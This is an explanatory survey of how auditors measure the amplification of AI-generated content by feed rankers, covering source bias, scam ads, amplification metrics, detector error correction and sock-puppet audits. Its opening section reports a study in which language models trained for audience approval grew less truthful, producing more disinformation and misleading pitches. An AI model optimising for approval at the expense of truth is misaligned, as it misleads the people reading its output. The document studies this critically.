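In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) measured whether text became less truthful as it became more appealing, but they used simulated audiences. In their social media task, two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different biographies, who each chose between two posts about the same article. El and Zou trained the models on the posts the majority preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the models also learned to predict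 the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the trained models' posts about 1,024 new articles for disinformation.

With text feedback, Qwen beat its original version in 57.5% of comparisons. Its rate of disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to about 49, even though the prompts had told the models to remain truthful. El and Zou correctly report this as a 188.6% increase, but that sounds more dramatic than the absolute figures.

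Llama also became more popular, winning 52.4% of comparisons after text feedback, but its disinformation rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Across all the tasks, which also included sales pitches and election campaigns, undesirable behaviour increased in nine of ten combinations of model and behaviour type, all except Llama's disinformation on social media.

The results were less consistent when El and Zou described the audience by age, income and similar traits instead of with biographies. Misleading sales pitches and populist campaign messages still became more common. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 77% with text feedback but fell by 12% with the simpler training method, and Llama's fell with both. Training for approval can evidently make a model less truthful, but whether it does depends on the model, the method and the audience.

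El and Zou's measure of disinformation is also broad. It includes a post that gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78. Human annotation agreed with the automated labels for social media disinformation on 18 of 20 posts, but 20 posts are too few to establish how accurate the labels are when only a few percent of posts contain disinformation.

El and Zou tested one result on people. In 925 comparisons of product descriptions, participants preferred the trained Llama model's version 56.2% of the time, close to its success rate with the simulated audience. This suggests that simulated approval can predict human approval in sales. They did not test social media posts this way, and readers of those might recognise a false claim and reject it. A model simulating the audience may also select text simply because it resembles its own.

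El and Zou's simulation has no ranker, so every audience member sees both posts. A ranker could strengthen the effect by giving winning posts more exposure, or weaken it by penalising posts that people report. OpenAI's training service rejected their attempt to train a model on election content, but they found no comparable restriction on training for sales or engagement.

### Rankers that favour machine-written text

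The loop could also start with the ranker, if rankers favour generated items before anyone has responded to them. Researchers call this "source bias". Most of the evidence comes from search, specifically neural retrievers, which match texts to queries much as X's feed finds candidate posts for a user.

The term comes from Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. They had a language model rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts and 109,739 Wikipedia passages, then searched a mixture of originals and rewrites. The rewrites had almost the same meaning as the originals, so an unbiased retriever would have favoured neither, but the neural retrievers tended to place the rewrites higher. The bias was stronger in the neural re-rankers, which reorder the first set of results.

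Two studies from 2026 reproduce the effect but trace it to training. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) tested retrievers before and after training on MS MARCO, a standard collection of search queries matched with relevant passages. Before this training, a retriever called Contriever ranked a relevant original passage first for 27.7% of the scientific queries and a relevant machine rewrite first for 22.7%. Afterwards, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%, reversing the preference. Training on machine-written text also produced a strong preference for it. If feed rankers behave the same way, their bias could grow as generated items fill the logs that engineers train them on.

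*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine-written text on every dataset, although nine of those 70 differences were not statistically significant. Results for the other eight were mixed.

Researchers disagree about what the retrievers respond to. Machine-written text usually has low perplexity, meaning that it is predictable to a language model. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Perplexity Trap* that retrievers overrate it for this reason. Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity using the retrievers' internal representations and found that it agreed with relevance little better than chance.

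Huang and colleagues partly reconcile these findings. In MS MARCO, passages labelled as relevant tend to have lower perplexity and slightly more specific vocabulary than the rest, and machine rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways. A retriever can therefore learn to treat these traits as signs of relevance. But perplexity accounts for only about 0.1% of the variation in the retrievers' scores, so other traits must matter more. Choosing training examples that balance such traits and removing the corresponding component from the retrievers' representations each reduced the bias toward machine rewrites.

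These findings may not carry over to feeds, where rankers learn mainly from engagement instead of relevance labels. In *Exploring the Escalation of Source Bias*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested recommenders and found that several popular models, which predict a user's next choice from earlier ones, ranked AI-generated text higher than human-written text. They then had simulated users click on the recommendations and retrained the models on those clicks. The preference for generated text grew as clicks on it increased, and once such text dominated the pool, the recommendations became less accurate. This experiment comes closest of these to a complete loop, but its results depend on how realistically the simulated users click.

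Source bias would increase the exposure of all generated items, including harmful ones. It is not harmful in itself, since a faithful rewrite of an accurate abstract does not mislead readers.

### Scam advertising on Facebook and Instagram

Some scam ads combine AI-generated content with automated delivery. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam ads. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of such ads received billions of impressions in the EU. Some used AI-generated or manipulated content to impersonate public figures and falsely suggest that those figures had profited from an investment. People who clicked typically reached a fraudulent page that might ask for their payment details.

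The Commission says that Meta did not adequately assess this tactic and failed to introduce or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that posted scam ads in bulk, often automatically. Meta had identified scam advertising as a risk in its first four annual assessments, and the risk remained largely unchanged. Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone replied, "We flat out reject this" (Markovic, 2026, *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads*). According to Stone, Meta removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025 and caught 92% of them before any user complained.

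The two sides' figures measure different things. An ad counts as one removal whether Meta removes it before anyone sees it or after a million impressions. Meta could therefore remove most scam ads early and still deliver billions of impressions from the rest.

Neither set of figures isolates the effect of combining a generator with a ranker. The billions of impressions cover all scam ads, and the Commission does not say how many used generated content. Scammers could also impersonate celebrities with ordinary photographs and invented quotations. An auditor estimating what the generator adds would need to know how many scam ads people would have made without it, and how well those ads would have performed. Estimating what the ranker adds would require knowing how much exposure the same ads would have received under a different delivery rule. The Commission did not need to answer either question,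 because its case is about whether Meta assessed and reduced the risk.

The case may also involve a feedback loop, because scammers who post ads in bulk could keep the faces and claims that draw clicks and generate more like them. The Commission's announcement describes automated posting but does not say whether scammers learn from the results.

### Measuring a loop over time

A one-day audit can miss a loop at any stage. In the health video example, an auditor who arrives on the first day finds that ranking raises the exaggerated share of exposures from 1% to 1.2%, and might conclude that the ranker hardly matters. An auditor who arrives after ten rounds finds a share of 52.3% in the ranked feed. Even with access to the full pool, this auditor would find that 46.7% of the videos in it are exaggerated and would attribute less than 6 points to the ranker. But if the platform had displayed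 videos at random from the beginning, the share would be only 8.6%, so most of the ranker's effect was already in the pool when the auditor arrived.

A company's live trials have the same weakness, because a new ranker that encourages creators to exaggerate will change the content available to both groups of users.

Users' tastes can also drift towards what they watch, a process that *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* examines in theory. When a feed gets worse over several months, the cause could therefore be a change in the content supply, the ranker or the user's tastes. An auditor who repeats the measurement needs records that help separate these causes.

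| What to record each time | What a change would suggest |
|---|---|
| Feeds of new accounts with identical settings and behaviour | The supply or the ranker has changed |
| Feeds of accounts that have run since the start, compared with the new ones | The accounts' history is affecting what they see |
| The generator's responses to a fixed set of prompts | The developer has changed the model |
| Upload dates, view counts and near-copies of successful items | Creators are copying what won |
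| Scores for a fixed set of posts, if the platform provides them | The ranker has changed |

The auditor has to apply the same definition of harm throughout, or a change in labelling could look like a change in the feed.

The order of events matters too. If a loop is at work, a style should gain exposure, then become more common among new uploads, then gain exposure again. If uploads in that style increase at the same time on platforms with chronological feeds, a news event or a new version of the generator is a more likely explanation. To see the order, the auditor has to measure more often than the loop repeats. Creators can copy a successful video within hours, while a developer may retrain a model only every few months. For scam ads, the auditor would also need to know how much each advertiser spent, because a scammer can buy more exposure for an ad that is no more engaging than the last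 one.

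## Measuring exposure to generated content and its amplification

Auditors have to count generated items to follow a feedback loop or estimate an interaction contrast, and the result depends on the stage at which they count. The supply share is the fraction of available items that are generated, and the exposure share is the fraction of displayed items that are generated. The ranker accounts for only part of the difference between the two shares, because the platform narrows the supply to a candidate pool before ranking.

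Suppose generated videos make up 40% of uploads, 25% of an account's candidate pool and 35% of its feed. Candidate selection lowered their share by 15 percentage points, and the ranker then raised it by 10. An auditor who compared only uploads with the feed would find a 5-point reduction and miss the ranker's amplification. Outside auditors cannot see the pool, so they usually estimate the ranker's effect by comparing the ranked feed with another feed, ideally one drawn from the same pool.

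The supply share is also hard to define and measure. "Supply" could mean a day's uploads, everything on the platform, or only the items in a language the user understands. *Measured from the feed* (2026) estimates that people generate at least 6.2 billion videos a year, based mostly on counts published by six providers of AI video generators. One provider, Grok Imagine, accounts for about 3.8 billion of them. To calculate a supply share from this total, an auditor would need to know how many of these videos, and how many human-made ones, people post on a given platform.

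### The amplification ratio and algorithmic lift

Auditors compare a ranked feed with another feed in two main ways:

amplification ratio = share in ranked feed ÷ share in comparison feed

algorithmic lift = share in ranked feed − share in comparison feed

If generated videos are 30% of the ranked feed and 20% of the comparison feed, the ratio is 1.5 and the lift is 10 percentage points. Many studies subtract 1 from the ratio and report the result as a percentage, so a ratio of 1.5 appears as 50%.

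Measuring amplification as a percentage-point increase or as a ratio can change which content appears to have gained most. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) examined the first 100 posts in both the chronological and the ranked feeds of several hundred X users. Entertainment accounts supplied 42.4% of posts in the chronological feeds and 51.6% in the ranked ones, an increase of 9.2 percentage points and a ratio of 1.22. Political activists supplied 21.5% and 27.3%, a smaller increase (5.8 points) but a larger ratio (1.27).

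Some invented cases show where each measure fails.

| Case | Comparison feed | Ranked feed | Ratio | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare content | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3 | 0.2 points |
| Content absent from the comparison feed | 0% | 2% | undefined | 2 points |
| Content that is already common | 60% | 90% | 1.5 | 30 points |

The ratio is undefined when the comparison feed contains none of the content, and it is unstable when that feed contains very little, because one extra video there can halve it. It also has a ceiling. If 60% of the comparison feed is generated, the ratio cannot exceed 1.67 even if the ranker shows only generated content. Lift avoids division by zero but makes rare content look unimportant. Two extra videos per thousand may matter if they encourage self-harm, even though the same increase in harmless cartoons would be trivial. In a feed that contains only generated items, the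 generated share is 100% whatever the ranker does, so an auditor has to measure particular types of generated content instead.

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) found in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* that X's ranked feed amplified toxic and polarising posts for accounts run by a language model. They used both measures. They calculated the ratio from averages over all accounts, but used lift for a single account on a single day because the chronological feed often contained no toxic posts.

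Measured amplification also depends on whether the ratio is calculated before or after averaging across accounts. Suppose the generated share rises from 1% to 4% for one account and falls from 50% to 40% for another. The average of the two ratios, 4 and 0.8, is 2.4, which looks like strong amplification. But the average share falls from 25.5% to 22%, for a ratio of 0.86. Morosini and colleagues average the shares first, which stops accounts with tiny baselines from dominating the result.

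Neither measure accounts for how much people watch. If a user watches 300 videos a day in a ranked feed that is 20% generated, and would watch 100 in a chronological feed that is 25% generated, the ratio is 0.8 and the lift is −5 points, but the ranked feed delivers 60 generated videos a day instead of 25. This is a realistic concern, since *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) found that users who lost the ranked feed in Meta's 2020 election experiment spent substantially less time on Facebook and Instagram. An auditor concerned about repetition should report daily exposures as well as the share.

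### Kapwing's counts on TikTok and YouTube

One widely quoted type of figure is measured without a comparison feed. For *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, with data as of May 2026, Kapwing opened a new TikTok account and classified 294 of the first 500 videos (59%) as "AI slop". On a new YouTube account, it counted 104 of the first 500 Shorts (21%). One heading in the report gives TikTok's share as one in three, which doesn't match the count. Kapwing sells video tools, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, though that doesn't make the counts wrong.

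The counts are evidence that a new user can meet a great deal of generated video, but they don't measure amplification, which also depends on how much of the supply is slop. If 20% of the videos TikTok could have shown the account were slop, the amplification ratio would be 2.9. If 59% were, it would be 1, and if 80% were, slop would make up a smaller share of the feed than of the supply. Kapwing suggests that the high share may come from "sheer saturation", and notes that TikTok had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025. Without the total number of videos, though, that figure doesn't give slop's share of the supply either.

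One account per platform is also too few. TikTok adapts to what an account does, so the 500 videos are not independent draws, and the usual margin of error for the 59% figure, about 4 percentage points, does not apply. A researcher who pauses to work out whether a video is generated adds to its viewing time, which TikTok may treat as interest. A second account in another city, or one run by a researcher who paused less, might have produced a very different figure, and a single account gives no way to estimate how different.

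Kapwing's definition of slop is also hard to apply. It covers careless, low-quality content that people distribute to farm views or sway opinion, so a coder would have to judge both quality and motive. In practice, Kapwing counted videos with obvious AI visuals, along with low-quality compilations that had clearly AI-generated scripts and voices. This rule would include a carefully made but visibly generated video and miss a convincing fake. The 59% could therefore be above or below the true share of generated videos.

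Kapwing also examined 10,742 videos featured on TikTok's pages for popular tags. The share of slop ranged from 1.3% in fashion to 57.4% in videos for children. TikTok chooses which videos to feature, so these shares are not a supply baseline either, but they vary widely by topic. A feed could therefore contain many generated videos because the ranker promotes children's videos, even if it doesn't promote generated videos over others on the same topic.

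### Uploads and streams on Deezer

The music streaming service Deezer publishes figures on both uploads and streams of AI-generated music. It receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to the company announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams. Deezer removes tracks it detects as AI-generated from its algorithmic recommendations and excludes them from its editorial playlists.

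The 2% figure covers listening to the whole catalogue, including decades of older recordings, while the 50% figure covers only new arrivals. Dividing one by the other therefore doesn't show that this policy cuts exposure to generated music by 96%. Most new human-made tracks may also attract few listeners. Streams measure engagement, so they leave out tracks that Deezer displayed but nobody played.

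Wendel reports that up to 85% of streams of fully generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If that is still true, genuine listening to these tracks could be as low as 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

The trend over time is weak evidence about whether Deezer's policy limits the reach of generated music. In April, Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) gave the same 1–3% range for streams. Supply then grew while the stream share stayed within that range, which fits the company's view that the policy works, but the share could have tripled without leaving the range. Deezer could test the policy directly by leaving a random sample of generated tracks in its recommendations and comparing their streams with those of the excluded tracks.

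### How auditors identify generated items

Estimating any of these shares requires telling generated items from human-made ones. Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a method does this. Sensitivity is the fraction of generated items that it identifies as generated, and specificity is the fraction of human-made items that it identifies as human-made.

Provenance labels are the easiest evidence to collect. A creator can declare that a video is generated, or the platform can read a metadata record that the generator attached to the file. In *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) checked how often labels are missing. In June 2025 they examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags in Germany, Poland and Spain. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery, and only about half of those were labelled. On Instagram they found 13 posts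 with AI imagery, and three of them (23%) were labelled.

Labels therefore had a sensitivity of roughly 50% on TikTok, and perhaps less on Instagram, although 13 posts are too few for a firm estimate. The true figures may be lower still, because the human coders probably missed some generated posts too. The way an auditor collects the data can also reduce sensitivity. Instagram's web version did not display AI labels, so a program that browsed the site on a desktop computer would have recorded no labelled posts. On TikTok, some creators disclosed their use of AI only in a hashtag that was hidden until viewers expanded the description.

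A watermark is a pattern that a generator hides in the pixels or sound for matching software to detect. It can survive some edits that strip out metadata, but the software can't identify videos from generators that don't add one. Suppose that watermarking generators make 60% of the generated videos in a feed, and the software recognises 95% of those. Its sensitivity for all generated videos is then only 57%, although a developer testing its own watermark would report 95%.

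Detectors look instead for traces that a generator leaves unintentionally. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that its detector misses about 2 in every 1,000 generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human-made ones. On a day with 90,000 tracks of each kind, that would mean missing about 180 generated tracks and wrongly flagging at most nine human-made ones. These rates are excellent, but they are self-reported, and the detector works best on generators for which Deezer has examples. The rates are also for music, and an auditor can't assume that a detector would do as well on short videos, which people crop, compress and overlay with text.

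Human coders can judge any format, but are increasingly unreliable. In an Ipsos survey of 9,000 people commissioned by Deezer, 97% failed to tell generated songs from human-made ones in a blind test with two generated songs and one real one. If passing meant classifying all three correctly, coin-toss guessing would have given a pass rate of 12.5%. The actual rate of 3% would then be well below chance, which suggests that listeners shared a mistaken idea of what generated music sounds like. Averaging several coders' judgements would not remove an error they all make. Trained coders who examine an account's other posts should do better than survey listeners, but they may still struggle with photorealistic content, which by Stanusch and colleagues' count made up over 80% of the AI content they found.

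### Correcting for detection errors

If an auditor knows a method's sensitivity and specificity, simple algebra can correct the count. The items a method flags consist of the generated items it catches and the human-made items it flags by mistake:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

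Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% flags 30% of a feed as generated. The corrected share is (0.30 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.25 ÷ 0.75, which is 33%. The observed share is too low because the detector missed more generated items (6.7% of the feed) than it wrongly flagged human-made ones (3.3%).

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The corrected estimate would be 45% if the sensitivity were actually 60%, and 29% if the sensitivity were 80% but the specificity were 90%. The division also magnifies sampling error, here by a third. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%, the formula fails because the detector is equally likely to flag generated and non-generated items.

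False positives matter most when generated items are rare. If 1% of a feed is generated, the same detector flags about 5.8% of the feed, and about six in seven flagged items are human-made. If the detector flagged only 4% of a sample, the formula would give a negative share of generated items. This could happen by chance, or because the real specificity is higher than the auditor thought.

Detector errors that occur at the same rates in both feeds make amplification look smaller. If the true share of generated content is 40% in the ranked feed and 20% in the comparison feed, but the detector reports 35% and 20%, the ratio falls from 2 to 1.75 and the lift from 20 percentage points to 15.

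Detection errors that differ between feeds can create an apparent effect where there is none. Suppose that 30% of each feed is generated and the specificity is 95% in both, but the sensitivity is 90% in the ranked feed and 60% in the chronological one.

| | Ranked feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| True generated share | 30% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% |
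| Observed share | 30.5% | 21.5% |

The auditor would report a ratio of 1.42 and a lift of 9 points, although the ranker had no effect. This could easily happen, because ranked feeds show popular videos more often, and more viewers have had the chance to report those videos as generated and prompt the platform to label them. If a ranker instead demotes labelled videos, the generated ones that remain in the ranked feed will mostly be unlabelled, and an auditor who counts labels will overestimate how much the ranker has reduced exposure.

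Deezer removes from its recommendations every track that its detector flags as AI-generated, so any generated tracks left there are ones the detector missed. Running the same detector on the recommendations would find almost nothing, however many generated tracks had slipped through. An outside auditor would need a different detection method.

To guard against such errors, an auditor can draw a random sample from each feed, including items the detector did not flag, and have coders check them without knowing which feed they came from. The auditor can then estimate the detector's error rates for each feed and correct each feed's share of generated content before comparing them. This works only if the coders are more accurate than the detector, and for music they apparently are not. The auditor could instead test the detector on planted items of known origin, though these may be easier or harder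 to recognise than items in real feeds.

### Chronological feeds as a baseline

Twitter ran the best-known comparison of a ranked feed with a chronological one. When it introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the old feed, which showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) compared this control group, which included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with a treatment group drawn from another 4% of users. The study tracked posts by legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020.

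In six of the seven countries, ranking amplified the largest mainstream right-wing party more than its left-wing counterpart. The gap was widest in Canada, where ranking amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. Huszár and colleagues did not find that ranking favoured far-left or far-right parties over moderate ones.

Huszár and colleagues introduced the amplification ratio in a form based on reach instead of share. Reach is the number of users who saw at least one post from a group. Ranking can increase every group's reach at once, as it did for every party they studied, whereas one type of content can gain share only if another loses it. A user who saw one generated video also counts the same toward reach as a user who saw two hundred, so reach is a poor measure of the repetitive feeds that concern the European Commission.

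Measuring amplification by reach can also give different results for groups and individuals. Huszár and colleagues found no significant link between party and amplification when they examined politicians individually, because members of a party often reach the same people. In an invented example, two parties have two politicians each, and each politician reaches 10 users in the chronological feed and 20 in the ranked feed, so the ranker amplifies all four equally. If the first party's politicians reach the same 10 users in the chronological feed but different users in the ranked feed, the party's combined reach rises from 10 to 40, a ratio of 4. If the second party's politicians reach different users in both feeds, its combined reach rises from 20 to 40, a ratio of 2. An auditor comparing generated channels with human-made ones could run into the same problem, especially if one company runs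 many channels for the same audience.

The ranker influences even a randomised chronological group, whose members see posts that people in the ranked group have found and shared. Huszár and colleagues expected this to make their two groups more alike, so their figures probably underestimate the effect of ranking. Creators also make content to suit the ranker, and their posts appear in chronological feeds too. In the earlier example of exaggerated health videos, most of the ranker's effect was already present in the supply of videos by the tenth round.

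The ranker also affects whom people follow. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 X users in the United States to the ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, then examined what the chronological feed would show them. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those switched to the ranked feed ended up with 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who stayed. The estimate is imprecise (a difference of 9 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 2.6 to 15.5) and comes from the minority of participants who ran a browser extension. But it suggests that a long-standing user's chronological feed partly reflects what the ranker recommended in the past. If someone follows twenty channels of generated videos because the ranker once promoted them, comparing that person's two feeds will understate the ranker's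 influence.

A chronological feed also usually draws from a smaller pool of posts. On X, that pool includes only posts from accounts the user follows, while the ranked feed also draws on other accounts. As Morosini and colleagues point out, the ratio they report therefore measures the whole effect of switching feeds, not just the effect of ranking.

An audit can avoid this by comparing what the accounts a person follows published with what the ranked feed displayed from them, as in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*. Suppose these accounts publish 1,000 posts, 100 of them generated, and the feed displays 200 of those posts, 30 of them generated. The generated share rises from 10% to 15%, a ratio of 1.5. Both shares refer to the same set of posts, so the ratio is a cleaner estimate of how the platform selects among them. But it leaves out recommended posts from accounts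 the person doesn't follow, which is where someone who follows no generated channels would encounter generated content.

### Other baselines

A non-personalised feed shows everyone in a country much the same items. Comparing it with a personalised feed helps measure what personalisation adds, but it may still be ranked by engagement. If a platform fills it with the most popular videos, and generated videos are popular, the generated share could be high in both feeds and the ratio between them close to 1, even though engagement drove both. TikTok says it similarly shows new users popular content for a broad audience until it learns what they like. Kapwing's 59% is therefore closer to a baseline than to a measurement of amplification. An auditor could train an account on some interest and compare its feed with that of a new account.

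A third option is to compare the feed with what users say they want. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten posts from the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. Participants rated the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see similar ones. Comparing both feeds for the same person at the same moment controls for differences between users.

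The ranked posts expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24. Users liked the ranked posts only slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, and liked the political ones less, by 0.18. Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each user from the ten posts that the user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the ranked feed, but mainly because users had chosen fewer posts from their political opponents. This result is a rough guide to what a full-scale version would show, because each user had only about 20 posts to choose from, half of which Twitter's ranker had selected.

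This baseline could show whether a ranker displays more generated content than people want, though that depends on whether users know what they are rating. In the Ipsos survey, 45% of music streamers said they would like to filter out fully generated music, according to Wendel. But almost none could recognise it by ear, so ratings of unlabelled songs might not reflect this preference. An auditor could ask users to rate the same items with and without labels to separate their opinion of the item from their opinion of AI.

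No choice of baseline explains why a ranker favours something. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reanalysed Milli and colleagues' data and found that right-leaning accounts gained the most visibility from ranking, but that this advantage disappeared after controlling for how agitating the accounts' posts were, whether the accounts were verified, and whether Twitter's owner, Elon Musk, had replied to or reposted them. Ranking could likewise amplify generated videos because they are short or sensational, or because their creators post at the right time of day. The exposure is the same whatever the reason, but a rule against generated videos would do little if sensational human-made ones took their place.

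### Meta's 2020 experiments and the changing control group

During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta randomly assigned consenting Facebook and Instagram users to either a chronological feed or the existing ranked feed. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* reports that users with chronological feeds saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. A natural reading is that Facebook's ranker protects people from misinformation.

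Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, dispute that reading. Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, some intended to reduce the visibility of untrustworthy news. The experiment ran from September 24 to December 23, so the control group's feed changed partway through. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy news fell by about 24% as a share of news views on Facebook after November 3 and stayed lower until early March.

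The original study reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes lowered the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, then without them it would have been about 22% below the chronological feed's share (0.591 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 0.78). By this rough calculation, Facebook's usual ranker would still have shown a smaller share of untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, but the difference would have been only about half as large as the study reported.

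The calculation can't settle the dispute. The changes affected only part of the experiment, which would make the correction smaller. But Bagchi and colleagues note that election misinformation may have surged at the time, in which case the changes may have had a bigger effect than the 24% suggests. The two studies also define untrustworthy content differently. The original study counted posts by users with at least two reports against them, while Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news outlets.

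The original study acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. Its critics object that readers were not told the system had changed during the experiment. According to *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, none of the original publications from the collaboration explicitly mentioned the break-glass measures. The public still does not know exactly when most of them took effect or what they did, so nobody outside Meta can fully correct for them.

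An audit of generated content faces the same risk, since a platform can change its labels, its detector or its treatment of generated videos at any time. An auditor could make a sudden change visible by recording the ranked and chronological feeds every day and reporting weekly results instead of one average. If the share of generated videos dropped only in the ranked feed, a change to the ranker would be a likely cause. If it dropped in both, the supply or the labelling may have changed, and the auditor could find out which by rerunning a fixed detector on saved copies of the videos.

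## Scripted sock puppets and personas run by language models

An auditor who wants to record feeds every day and know exactly what each account did beforehand usually has to run the accounts. Each of these accounts, called sock puppets, follows a behaviour policy that sets how it responds to each item. The policy can be a short script, such as "watch every video for 30 seconds", or a language model playing a persona (a specified user profile). The choice of policy affects the results because the ranker responds to what the account does.

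### From a new account to a comparison

Most sock puppet audits go through the same stages:

1. **Set the profile.** The auditor creates accounts, or clean browser profiles, and fixes what the platform can see, such as stated age and location. Groups should differ only in the factor under study.
2. **Train the account.** The account watches, likes or follows content that signals an interest.
3. **Record the feed.** Software logs each item, its position, the time and the account's response.
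4. **Label the items.** Coders or a classifier decide which items have the property of interest, ideally without knowing which group saw them.
5. **Compare the groups.** The auditor calculates a figure for each account, such as the share of its feed that is toxic, and compares these figures between groups.

*Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube Political and Misinformation Recommendations* (Chouaki, Nazir and Siby, 2026) used sock puppets to test whether reading news elsewhere changes what YouTube recommends. Each sock puppet first watched a sports video, because YouTube's homepage was otherwise empty, and recorded its recommendations as a baseline. Then, each day for five days, it visited 20 news articles and returned to YouTube. A control group visited no articles, which helps separate the effect of the articles from changes that would have happened anyway.

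Chouaki and colleagues ran the audit in Chrome, which allowed tracking, and in Brave, which blocked it. In preliminary results from 100 sock puppets, recommendations became slightly more similar to known false claims in Chrome (by 0.0134 on a scale from −1 to 1) but not in Brave. The browsers also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of tracking.

### How fast TikTok amplifies an interest

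*Dynamics of algorithmic content amplification on TikTok* (2026), published in EPJ Data Science, reports that TikTok typically starts to amplify an interest within the first 200 videos. In a preprint of the study, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) describe 42 US-based accounts that browsed TikTok between June and August 2024, most of them for about a week. Some had an interest in gaming, some in food and some in both. GPT-3.5 Turbo used each video's description and hashtags to classify whether it matched the account's interest. A script then liked each match, rewatched it up to three times and followed its creator, but left other videos after 5–10% of their length.

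To find when amplification began, Baumann and colleagues turned each feed into a sequence of matches and non-matches, then used a statistical method to locate the point where the rate of matches changed. On average, this happened after about 66 videos for gaming accounts, 140 for food accounts and 93 for accounts with both interests. Over the whole audit, 67.4% of the gaming accounts' videos were matches, compared with 52.3% for food accounts and 67.2% for accounts with both interests.

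The study has no neutral baseline because TikTok removed the accounts without interests. Baumann and colleagues instead compared each account with its own early feed and with accounts that had the other interest. Only 2–4% of the videos shown to several gaming accounts were about food, so an interest in food raised the share of food videos more than tenfold. They chose gaming and food partly because both are common on TikTok. Amplification might start later for a rare subject, since the account would have fewer chances to signal its interest.

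Accounts that received more matches saw a smaller variety of hashtags, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.92. Part of this relationship is expected, because videos on one subject tend to share hashtags.

### Why accounts count, not videos

The 42 accounts watched 128,148 videos but, as with Kapwing's 500, these are not independent draws. Small differences at the start can shift an account's whole feed. Two of the gaming accounts ran the same policy over the same dates, June 12 to 20, but gaming made up 55.0% of the 2,813 videos in one account's data and 66.0% of the 1,676 in the other's. If each video were an independent draw, the two shares would seldom differ by more than 3 percentage points.

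A standard formula estimates how much information such data contain:

effective number of videos = total videos ÷ (1 + (videos per account − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ (rho) measures how much more alike two videos from the same account are than two from different accounts. It is 0 if the videos are independent and 1 if all of an account's videos are alike in the property the auditor measures. Suppose ρ is only 0.01 and 14 accounts each watch 2,500 videos. The 35,000 videos give about as much information as 1,350 independent ones. Doubling the number of videos each account watches would raise this effective number by only 26, but doubling the number of accounts would double it.

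An auditor can avoid this problem by comparing one figure per account, provided the accounts are independent. Accounts that share a prompt or a start date may not be independent.

### Partisan accounts on YouTube and TikTok

The largest of these audits relied on simple scripts. In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 sock puppets, none of them signed in to a Google account. Each sock puppet watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos, all from one of five political categories ranging from very left to very right. Haroon and colleagues inferred a video's slant by looking at the people who tweeted it and checking which well-known partisans they followed on Twitter.

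After training, the first recommendation on the homepage was very left for 58.0% of the very-left puppets and very right for 65.5% of the very-right ones. Across the eight recommendations visible without scrolling, the shares were 33.6% and 48.0%. The puppets then followed YouTube's "up next" recommendations for 20 steps. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average score of the very-right videos that very-right puppets watched rose only from 0.77 to 0.79. With so many puppets, even this shift was statistically significant, but Haroon and colleagues consider it too small to matter much.

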